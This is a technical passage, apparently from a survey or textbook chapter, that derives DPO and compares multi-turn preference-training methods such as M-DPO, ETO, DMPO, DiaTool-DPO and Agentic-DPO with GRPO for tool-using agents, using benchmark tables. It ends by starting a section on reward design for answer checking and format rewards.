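The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs from $\pi$, so both terms fit into one average:

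$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over outputs, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is now $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with high-reward outputs made more likely. If $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by about 2.7.

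Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which gives the probability that the chosen output $y_w$ beats the rejected output $y_l$ as $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in the difference. Let $\ell_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ be an output's log-ratio under the policy in training. Putting that policy in place of $\pi^*$, and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences, gives the DPO loss:

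$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the chosen output's log-ratio to +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference policy. The rejected output's log-ratio has fallen to −3, making it about a twentieth as probable as under the reference policy. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. Before training, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

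The gradient raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$, scaled by $\beta$ times a weight of $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. This weight started at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. If the model had the order wrong, with a margin of −0.5, the weight would be 0.62. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so −5 and −10 would give the same loss as +2 and −3. DPO can therefore make the chosen output less probable if the rejected output's log-probability falls further.

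### When the output includes tool replies

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the model's choices and the tool's replies. In the earlier notation, it is $\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$. The tool behaves the same way whichever policy calls it, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

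Only the model's own tokens count. Observation masking, which PPO and GRPO need as a correction, follows here from the algebra.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that putting this sum into the DPO loss is correct only if the call and what came before it fully determine the tool's reply. The formula for $\pi^*$ makes every high-reward output more likely. Applied to whole trajectories, it would also make lucky tool replies more likely, which no policy can do.

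Their derivation works backwards from the last turn. Let $V(h_t)$ be the best achievable reward from history $h_t$ onwards, on average and after subtracting the KL penalty. Solving for the best policy at each turn and adding up the results gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)} + V(h_1) + \sum_{t<T}\Big(V(h_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{t+1})\mid h_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

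DPO uses the first term. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels within a pair. The third measures the luck in the tool's replies. Suppose a search finds a useful page half the time, and the expected value afterwards is 0.9 with the page and 0.1 without it. The expected value before the reply is 0.5, so the reply contributes +0.4 or −0.4. If the run that found the page wins the comparison, DPO credits the model's text for a gain that came from chance.

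When the tool is deterministic, the third term is zero and the loss is exact. A Python interpreter is usually deterministic, as is a search engine over a frozen collection of documents, but a live website or a simulated customer is not. For tools with random replies, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the third term and using the estimate to correct the margin. This would reintroduce a network much like PPO's critic, and they left it for future work.

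### The experiment with mathematics agents

Xiong and colleagues call their loss M-DPO, for multi-turn DPO. They also derive M-KTO, a multi-turn version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which uses single trajectories labelled good or bad instead of pairs. It compares each trajectory's summed log-ratio with a baseline, the policy's average divergence from the reference.

They first fine-tuned models on 510,000 examples of solving maths problems with Python, then trained them for three rounds, each on about 20,000 new questions. In each round they sampled 30 attempts per question, 20 from the current model and 10 from an earlier version. They discarded attempts that gave the right answer even though the last program had failed, since the model had probably memorised the answer. They then paired a randomly chosen correct attempt with a randomly chosen wrong one. After each round, the new model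 became the reference policy for the next.

These are the percentages correct for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| + imitating its own correct attempts | 79.2 | 47.3 |
| + DPO without masking tool output | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| + M-DPO, original reference kept | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| + M-DPO, round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
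| + M-DPO, round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| + M-DPO, round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| + M-KTO | 82.1 | 49.5 |

The models date from 2024 and the tests from 2021, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores. Learning from failures clearly improved on imitating successes alone. Masking helped all four models tested, by between 1.1 and 2.5 points. It had a much larger effect in *Search-R1*, perhaps because a search engine returns whole passages while an interpreter usually returns a short result. This training improved first-attempt accuracy, but when given more than 16 attempts per question, the models solved about as many problems before it as after it.

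The best version also departs from the theory by updating the reference policy each round. This lets the model drift far from its starting point, which the original objective penalises, but keeping the reference fixed lowered the GSM8K score by almost four points. Xiong and colleagues suspect that staying close to the starting point matters less when an answer check supplies an accurate reward.

The labels also depart from the Bradley–Terry model. With rewards of 1 and 0, it predicts that a correct attempt beats a wrong one 73% of the time, but here the correct attempt always wins. No finite margin minimises the loss on such data, so something else has to keep training from widening the margin too far. In this experiment, that limit came largely from the learning rate and the length of training. The best models typically appeared after 150 to 600 steps, and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, about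 two to five times the final settings, ruined the model's reasoning within a few steps.

A common remedy for falling probabilities is to add an imitation term on the chosen attempts. In the third round, this term raised their log-probability from −166 to −126 but lowered final accuracy to 81.7% and 49.5%. It helped only when the starting model had received very little fine-tuning. A drop in the chosen attempts' probability therefore does not reliably indicate that training is going wrong.

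### Where the failures come from

This way of building pairs works only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. In the first round, the model solved 92.5% of the questions at least once when given 30 attempts at each, but only 60% when given six. On a harder task, the model might never succeed.

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) instead took the successful trajectories from experts. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), first fine-tunes an agent on expert trajectories. The agent then tries each training task once. If its reward differs from the expert's, the two runs form a pair, and the expert's run is almost always the chosen one. The failures are informative because they are mistakes the agent makes itself. ETO used the same masked loss as M-DPO six months before Xiong and colleagues worked out when that loss is exact.

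With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ETO raised the average reward on WebShop from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100. On ScienceWorld, a text-based set of school science experiments, it raised the reward from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations, where an agent trained to boil water might have to boil lead. On familiar tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, ETO raised the score from 60.0 to 68.6, while PPO lowered it to 22.1. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to PPO's instability, but a single run that fails this badly is weak evidence about PPO in general.

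Much of the improvement came from the expert data. When Song and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and trained the untuned model on pairs of its own runs, its WebShop reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Training it to imitate its own best attempts raised the reward to 48.4, and then adding ETO raised it to 51.2. DPO seems to work better when the agent is already competent.

### Runs of different lengths

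Expert runs and failed runs rarely have the same number of turns. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that this breaks DPO's derivation. They give every turn its own reward, and solving for those rewards leaves a normalizing term, $\log Z(h_t)$, at every turn. These terms differ between the two runs, so they don't cancel.

Their method, DMPO, makes two changes. It first replaces the penalty on the policy with a penalty on its *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions that the policy encounters, with later turns discounted. This is one distribution over all situations, so it has a single constant $Z$. The longer run would still contribute more copies of $\log Z$, so DMPO also divides each run's total by the sum of its discounts. The final loss looks like M-DPO with a weight on each turn,

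$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $t$ counts from 0. In a five-turn run with $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early decisions count most.

*SDPO* (2025), which applies DPO to segments of social dialogues, argues that DMPO misapplies the Bradley–Terry model and does not justify its length correction. The derivation by Xiong and colleagues also suggests that the problem comes from giving each turn its own reward. With one reward for the whole trajectory and deterministic tools, the $V$ terms cancel between turns, however many there are. Shi and colleagues concede that no loss is exact in general when the environment is dynamic, and describe DMPO as a good approximation.

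DMPO is therefore best judged by its results, which are modest. When some of the losing runs were repetitive or meaningless, DMPO beat plain DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain DPO won both comparisons on familiar ALFWorld tasks, one of them by 0.041. DMPO's clearest benefit came with long, noisy losing runs, which hurt plain DPO badly but barely affected DMPO.

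With cleaner data, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop against 0.698 for ETO, and 0.724 against 0.685 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. But in their own paper, Song and colleagues report a higher score for ETO on those ScienceWorld tasks, 0.738 when converted from their 100-point scale. They also started from a much better fine-tuned model (0.674 after the same conversion, against 0.568 for Shi and colleagues), so the quality of the starting model may matter more than the choice of loss. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) has since applied DMPO to command-line agents, pairing higher- and lower-scoring runs from the same environment.

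### Learning when to ask and when to decline

Sometimes an agent should not call a tool. If a user asks for a flight without giving a date, the agent should ask for the date, and if no tool can do what the user wants, it should decline. An agent trained mostly on successful calls may instead invent the date or misuse a tool.

*DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs for these cases automatically. It divides a dialogue into five states: the start, tool selected but details missing, tool selected and details complete, waiting for the tool, and finished. A correct dialogue moves through these states in an order that depends on the request. If details are missing, the chosen dialogue asks for them, while the rejected one skips that state and calls the tool with invented values. If the request is complete, the rejected dialogue asks a needless question or declines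 to help. If no tool fits, the chosen dialogue declines at once.

The pairs were made from existing tool-use dialogues by having GPT-4 remove details from the requests and by deleting tools from the available list. This produced 16,794 pairs, of which 1,129 teach the model to decline. Training masks both the user's turns and the tool's.

In this data, the chosen dialogue is always longer than the rejected one when the agent should ask and always shorter when it should decline. DMPO does not fully correct for this difference in length, because its turn weights add up to more in a longer dialogue. With $\gamma$ close to 1, they sum to about 3 over five turns and 1.5 over two. Jung and colleagues therefore divide by that sum. They also subtract a fixed amount from the margin between the two dialogues, so the gradient fades only once the margin is larger.

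They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a Korean benchmark:

| Training | Correct calls | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.843 | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| + imitating the chosen dialogues | 0.457 | 0.806 | 0.913 |
| + DPO with no adjustments | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| + DPO with DMPO's turn weights | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.870 |
| + full DiaTool-DPO | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.913 |

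The second row is the strongest evidence for learning from pairs. Imitating good dialogues taught the model to ask questions and to decline, but it then got far fewer tool calls right. DPO taught the same behaviour without that drop in accuracy, presumably because the pairs also penalise needless questions and refusals.

The evidence for the adjustments to the loss is weaker. All the scores in the last two columns are consistent with a test of 36 questions on asking and 23 on declining. If that is the size of the test, the full method beat unadjusted DPO by four questions on asking and one on declining, in a single training run. On a proprietary 8-billion-parameter model, the method raised the score for asking from 0.694 to 0.833 but lowered the score for declining from 0.913 to 0.826. Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of pairs about declining.

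### What a pair of trajectories leaves out

A pair of whole trajectories shows which run was better but not which step made the difference. One wrong database query may be why one twenty-turn run fails and another succeeds, yet M-DPO lowers the probability of everything the model wrote in the losing run. If the runs opened with identical text, the gradients for that opening would cancel, but separately sampled runs usually differ in wording almost from the start. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats the agent as wrong from its first action.

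*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) still starts from trajectory-level DPO, but describes its supervision as coarse. According to *Drowning in Routine* (2026), routine turns add noise but no useful signal to trajectory-level training, which suggests the problem gets worse as runs get longer. Alternatives include pairing single actions taken from the same point and using the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model as rewards for individual steps.

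Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, reran ETO with newer Qwen3.5 models on the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | Fine-tuning only | ETO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 18.0 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| 4B | 20.4 | 32.6 | 35.4 |
| 9B | 21.7 | 20.9 | 40.0 |

ETO achieved most of GRPO's gain on the smaller models but none of it on the largest, where its standard deviation was 11.8 points. Chen and Yuille attribute this to the high variance of learning from full trajectories. The simulated customer may add to the problem, since its replies can vary, which makes the DPO loss inexact.

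Fixed pairs also become less useful as the model changes, because the stored failures become runs it would seldom produce, and making them rarer does little about its current mistakes. ETO collects new failures each round but keeps the same tasks and expert runs. Its scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld improved for two rounds and then declined, and on ALFWorld the agent was worse by the second round than after fine-tuning alone. M-DPO uses new questions and new attempts on both sides of each pair, and it was still improving in its third and last round. These results are consistent with fresh data helping, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

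Generating fresh pairs takes a lot of computation, though. Each M-DPO round took roughly 600,000 attempts, with all their interpreter calls, to produce 15,000 to 20,000 pairs. DPO saves computation by learning from stored data, but much of that saving disappears when new data has to be generated as the model changes.

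## Preferences between single tool calls, compared with online training

DPO can avoid penalising a whole run for one mistake by comparing two actions taken from the same point. Both actions share the same history, so that history can serve as the prompt, and DPO works as it does for a single chat reply. The compared text contains no tool replies, so the luck term that made the trajectory loss inexact disappears. Labelling the pairs becomes the hard part, because the result of the task may not be known until many turns later.

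### The expert's call against the student's

Chen and Yuille take their labels from expert trajectories. In Agentic-DPO, the chosen action is the expert's, and the rejected one is a mistake that the student (the model in training) would probably make at the same point. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the student on the expert trajectories and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. At each expert step, give the student the expert's history and sample four possible next actions.
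3. Discard any that don't parse, and any that make the same call as the expert with the same arguments.
4. Reject the remaining action that the student considers most likely. If none remains, skip the step.
5. Train on these pairs, then sample new actions from the updated student. The main experiments use five rounds.

The rejected call never runs, so a student that would have refunded the wrong order does no harm. Let $a^+$ be the expert's action, $a^-$ the student's and $h$ their shared history, and let $\ell_\theta(a)$ again be the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference. The loss is

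$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta_{\text{eff}}\big(\ell_\theta(a^+) - \ell_\theta(a^-)\big)\Big)\Big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid h)\big], \qquad \beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|,|a^-|)}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action, $\beta = 0.008$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The square root keeps long actions from dominating just because they have more tokens. The second term is an imitation anchor, which helps keep the expert's action from becoming less likely along with the student's.

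A tool call expresses a decision in a particular format. The same customer lookup could be written as a plain line of text or a block of JSON, and the tool could be named `find_user_id_by_name_zip` or `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`. With only one format, training might reinforce the format instead of the right call. Chen and Yuille therefore write both actions in a pair in the same format, drawn at random from four, and change the tool descriptions to match. They also insert wrong calls and their error messages into some histories, so that the student practises choosing the expert's action after a mistake.

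### What Agentic-DPO gained

Chen and Yuille tested the method on StableToolBench (calling web services), the retail part of τ-bench, and Mind2Web (choosing what to click or type on recorded web pages). The table shows results in percent for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, averaged over three runs. The "altered" column uses StableToolBench tasks with changes such as renamed tools or added irrelevant ones.

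| Training | StableToolBench | Altered | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 62.1 | 16.5 | 35.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.5 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning in several formats | 92.2 | 90.1 | 23.8 | 52.4 |
| Reweighted fine-tuning (DFT) | 93.0 | 90.7 | 33.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 92.5 | 91.1 | 20.9 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 88.6 | 84.9 | 40.0 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1 | 92.0 | 41.4 | 64.4 |

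On τ-bench, the difference between Agentic-DPO and GRPO is well within the noise, since their standard deviations are 3.5 and 2.5 points. With the smaller models, Agentic-DPO led by about three points, scoring 35.2% at 2 billion parameters and 38.5% at 4 billion. Matching online training without running any tools is impressive, but plain fine-tuning is a weak baseline. DFT, a variant of imitation learning that doesn't use rejected actions, achieved more than half of the gain over plain fine-tuning.

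The StableToolBench results are weaker evidence for learning from pairs, because most of the improvement came from fine-tuning in several formats and Agentic-DPO scored only 1.9 points higher. GRPO did poorly partly because all four attempts in a group often received the same reward.

The ablations used the 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench. The full method scored 90.9%. Without the initial fine-tuning, the score was 0% because the student never produced a valid call. Without the anchor, the score was 72.5%, lower than the 83.4% from fine-tuning alone in several formats. Removing the format changes and inserted mistakes lowered the score by only about three points on the standard tasks, but by about nine on the altered ones (from 85.5% to 76.6%).

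It is therefore unclear how much the rejected actions contribute. Chen and Yuille calculate that, at the start of training, the contrast between the two actions has an effect about an order of magnitude weaker than the anchor's. The anchor weakens as the expert's action becomes likely, so the contrast may matter more later, but the extra imitation could also explain part of the gain. Training with the anchor for the same number of steps, but without rejected actions, would help separate the effect of the contrast from that of the imitation.

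The paper also gives conflicting figures for fine-tuning in several formats. On the altered tasks, the 2-billion-parameter model trained this way scores 81.1% in the main results but about 61% in the breakdown by type of change. Agentic-DPO's advantage over this baseline is about four points using the first figure and more than 25 using the second.

### Letting the outcome label the pair

Agentic-DPO treats the expert's action as better than any other. If a shop's system can find a customer either by email address or by name and postcode, and the expert uses one method while the student uses the other, training may make the student less likely to make a call that would have worked.

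Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, compare calls by whether the task then succeeds. They build simulated tool environments that can return to a saved state, and programs that test whether a task has succeeded. A fine-tuned model first attempts a task. At selected points, the system restores the environment, samples a different action and lets the same model continue to the end, always choosing its most likely next token. If one action leads to success and another to failure, the two actions form a preference pair. DPO then trains only on the turn where the two runs diverged, and the continuations are used only to label that turn.

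These labels depend on the model's later behaviour, so a good search counts as a failure if the model then makes a careless mistake, and a clumsy call counts as a success if the model recovers. The preferred action is therefore the one that worked out better for this model, which may not be the one an expert would choose. That could be an advantage, because the model may not be able to carry out the plan behind the expert's choice.

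The method produced 1,150 pairs, compared with 30,395 successful trajectories for the initial fine-tuning. These are the percentages for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model:

| Training | τ²-bench | BFCL v4 multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 88.2 | 62.8 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning accounts for more than 90% of the total gain on every benchmark. The 3.4 points that DPO added on MCP-Atlas amount to three of its 89 tasks. DPO's effects were uneven. On BFCL, a test of function calling, the score on requests with missing details rose by 8.0 points, but the score on tasks with a missing function fell by 1.5. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, retail tasks improved by 6.1 points while telecom tasks stayed at 96.5%. Yuan and colleagues did not compare DPO with training the model further to imitate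 the preferred actions, so learning from pairs may explain only part of the gains.

This is a much smaller gain than Agentic-DPO's on τ-bench, probably because the fine-tuned model was already good. Yuan and colleagues also measured 47.4% for an untrained Qwen3-8B on the retail part of τ²-bench, while the newer and slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B started at 16.5% in Chen and Yuille's τ-bench test. The benchmarks differ, but a gap this large suggests that something in Chen and Yuille's set-up lowered the untrained model's score, which left more room for training to improve it.

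### A GRPO group as a set of pairs

GRPO scores attempts individually and DPO compares them, but their gradients have a common form. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* proves this for rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose $m$ of $G$ attempts succeed and $n$ fail, and let $s_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ be the direction that makes attempt $i$ more likely. GRPO's formula gives each success an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each failure one of $-\sqrt{m/n}$. The successes' advantages add up to $\sqrt{mn}$ and the failures' to $-\sqrt{mn}$. Because these totals balance, the gradient is an average over every pair of a success and a failure:

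$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i s_i = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{failures}}(s_i - s_j).$$

With two successes in eight attempts, there are 12 pairs, and the factor in front is $\sqrt{12}/8 \approx 0.43$. Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which only changes the factor to $mn/G^2$. DPO also moves the model along $s_i - s_j$ for each pair, but with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$.

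The proof assumes pass-or-fail rewards, a group with at least one success and one failure, and no clipping. It also leaves out GRPO's KL penalty and treats each trajectory as a whole, whereas standard GRPO divides by the trajectory's length. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form that keeps the clip. Its objective is the average clipped ratio of the successes minus that of the failures, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Tokens that have reached the clip stop contributing to the gradient.

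*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* also concludes that DPO keeps GRPO's optimisation direction while avoiding repeated sampling from the current policy, but the theorem doesn't establish this. GRPO gives all the pairs in a group the same weight, while DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already separates, so the two methods' combined updates can point in different directions even though all the weights are positive. The theorem also applies to a given set of attempts and doesn't address where they came from. The paper's own method samples at least four new runs per question from the current policy, so it doesn't avoid repeated sampling.

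Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, make a related argument using groups of two attempts, the smallest possible size. GRPO then gives advantages of +1 and −1 if exactly one attempt succeeds, and 0 otherwise. This is like DPO on a newly sampled pair, apart from the clip and the weights. A successful attempt gets +1 only when the other attempt fails, so its average advantage is $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. A failed attempt's average advantage is $-p$. Dr. GRPO gives these same advantages in a large group, so two attempts are enough to get the right signal on average, although each update is noisier.

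In maths experiments by Wu and colleagues, training with two attempts per question achieved 98.1% of the average performance of training with 16, using an eighth of the attempts and 21% of the training time. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models did slightly worse on all five tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model's results were mixed. The researchers also tried visual reasoning and code generation, but not tool use, where the two attempts may receive different replies to the same call.

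### Comparisons with the model held fixed

If the two losses are so closely related, how recently the training data was generated may matter more than which loss is used. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They compared GRPO with three versions of DPO, which trained on attempts from the starting model only, from a copy updated at intervals, or from the current model. They measured accuracy on the maths problems in Math500 and used AlpacaEval to measure how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's.

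| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, attempts from the starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| DPO, copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, current model | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO, current model | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Newer data clearly helped, while the choice of loss made little difference on maths. DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval but lost to it on another test of open-ended answers, which GPT-4o judged. The result for updates every 100 steps is useful for tool use because a system could collect attempts in large batches, so the slowest tool calls would delay training less often. But none of these tasks used tools, and each answer was a single response.

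*ReNCE* (2026) objects that both methods' maths scores were too modest to support strong claims, and reports that its own contrastive method beats online DPO. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of the advantage of repeated DPO rounds to the separate preference model they usually add. That could explain part of the gain on open-ended questions, but it does not explain the maths results well, because a program checks those answers and training on newer attempts still helped.

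The evidence conflicts for models that use tools. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to plan searches, calculations and other tool calls. DPO on whole trajectories scored 61.6% on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions, and 21.3% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for multi-turn agents, scored 69.6% and 33.1%. Both methods had access to fresh runs, so the choice of loss apparently mattered.

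The way the pairs were selected may be part of the reason. DPO used only the best and worst run in each group, ranked by a score that subtracts small penalties for tool calls and turns. If all four runs fail, the shortest failure can become the chosen example. With a pass-or-fail reward, that group would give GRPO no training signal.

Comparing smaller units closed the gap. The same paper also applies DPO to pairs of similar steps from the better and worse runs. This raised the scores to 76.0% and 36.2%, and giving more weight to pairs that were hard for the model raised them to 81.6% and 41.7%. The matched steps follow different histories, so they are less directly comparable than the actions in Agentic-DPO or Davinci-Tool.

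Agentic-DPO is only partly offline. Its histories come from a fixed set of expert runs, but its rejected actions come from the current student and change every round. This may explain why it tied with GRPO while offline DPO did poorly in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. Both results fit the idea that preference training needs mistakes from the current model, whether or not it also needs complete new runs.

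Few studies compare preference training with online training on tool use while holding everything else constant. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), for example, controls the model and data but doesn't include a preference method.

### Cost, safety and the model's own mistakes

Running tools during training takes time and money. In Chen and Yuille's τ-bench experiment with the 9-billion-parameter model, an Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as a fine-tuning step, and a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO pilot for web research with an 8-billion-parameter model, in which 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

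They then trained the model with 33,000 demonstrations and about 21,000 DPO pairs of whole trajectories. DPO improved on fine-tuning by 1.0 to 3.9 points on all six benchmarks. Their cost table lists the search fees for this training as zero, but collecting the demonstrations beforehand required searching the live web. Anyone who reuses the published data avoids that cost, whereas online training incurs search fees on every new run.

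Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning. They compare their agent, OffSeeker, with WebExplorer-8B, which, unlike OffSeeker, was trained online. OffSeeker scores higher on three benchmarks (GAIA, HLE and WebWalkerQA), and WebExplorer-8B scores higher on the other three (XBench-DeepSearch and both versions of BrowseComp, which tests hard web searches). The two agents used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

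The same results table includes scores for two agents before and after online training, which is a more informative comparison. On the English version of BrowseComp, online training raised the score of WebSailor-v2, which has 30 billion parameters, from 24.4 to 35.3, but raised DeepDive-9B's only from 5.6 to 6.3. DPO raised OffSeeker's from 10.6 to 12.8. Online training can therefore add much more than DPO did here, but it doesn't always.

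Offline training is also safer when tools act on the real world, because the student never executes its mistakes and so cannot cancel a booking or delete a record. But it also gets no training on what follows those mistakes. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that Agentic-DPO trains the student only at points in the expert's runs. An agent that opens the wrong customer's account on turn 3 may spend the next ten turns in situations no expert would have reached. The inserted mistakes help a little, but each is a single wrong call followed immediately by the expert's correct one.

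Fresh attempts reach those situations. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, places online preference training between offline pairs and full reinforcement learning, but notes that it still depends on what the model itself produces. An expert's action provides a good example even if no attempt finds the right call, which favours Agentic-DPO on tasks the model can't yet do.

Davinci-Tool covers some of the model's mistakes because its comparisons start from points in the model's own runs. But it needs environments that can restore a saved state and programs that check the result. A team that has built these already has most of what online reinforcement learning requires, so choosing DPO saves computation but little engineering. The case for offline pairs is stronger when the tools are live, slow or risky and good expert runs already exist.

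## Designing the reward

Online reinforcement learning needs a rule that scores each attempt, and the policy learns whatever raises the score. The simplest rule checks only the final answer. Many systems also reward the model for writing tool calls in a valid format, choosing the right tool and arguments, or making few calls. These extra rewards give the model more guidance, but they can also teach it behavior that raises the score without helping it complete the task.

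### Checking the answer

*Search-R1* rewards only exact matches, so if the reference answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", "Wilhelm Röntgen" gets no reward. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives partial credit on factual questions. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the reference answer, divides by the length of the longer answer to get $r$, and gives a reward of $1-r$ if $r$ is at most 0.5.

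Leaving out "Conrad" is seven edits in 22 characters, so the short name scores 0.68. But if the correct year is 1985 and the model answers 1986, the wrong answer scores 0.75, because only one of four characters differs. The softer rule gives partial credit to some right answers that exact match would reject, but it also rewards some wrong ones. Wu and colleagues kept exact match for most of their maths problems.

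### Rewarding valid format

A search runs only if the model puts its query between the markers that the training program looks for. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added a reward for this to the *Search-R1* set-up:

| | Valid format | Invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $1$ | $1-\lambda_f$ |
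| Wrong answer | $\lambda_f$ | $0$ |

Jin and colleagues set $\lambda_f$ to 0.4 for 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. At 0.4, a right answer in the wrong format earns 0.6 and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.4. Above 0.5, the wrong answer would earn more. They found that small values had little effect and that very large ones made the model overfit to the format.

These are the average accuracies on the seven question sets from *Search-R1*, without and with the format reward:

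| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 → 0.389 | 0.312 → 0.382 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 → 0.334 | 0.336 → 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 → 0.434 | 0.350 → 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 → 0.370 | 0.396 → 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 → 0.459 | 0.462 → 0.491 |
| 14B instruct | 0.433 → 0.456 | 0.446 → 0.471 |

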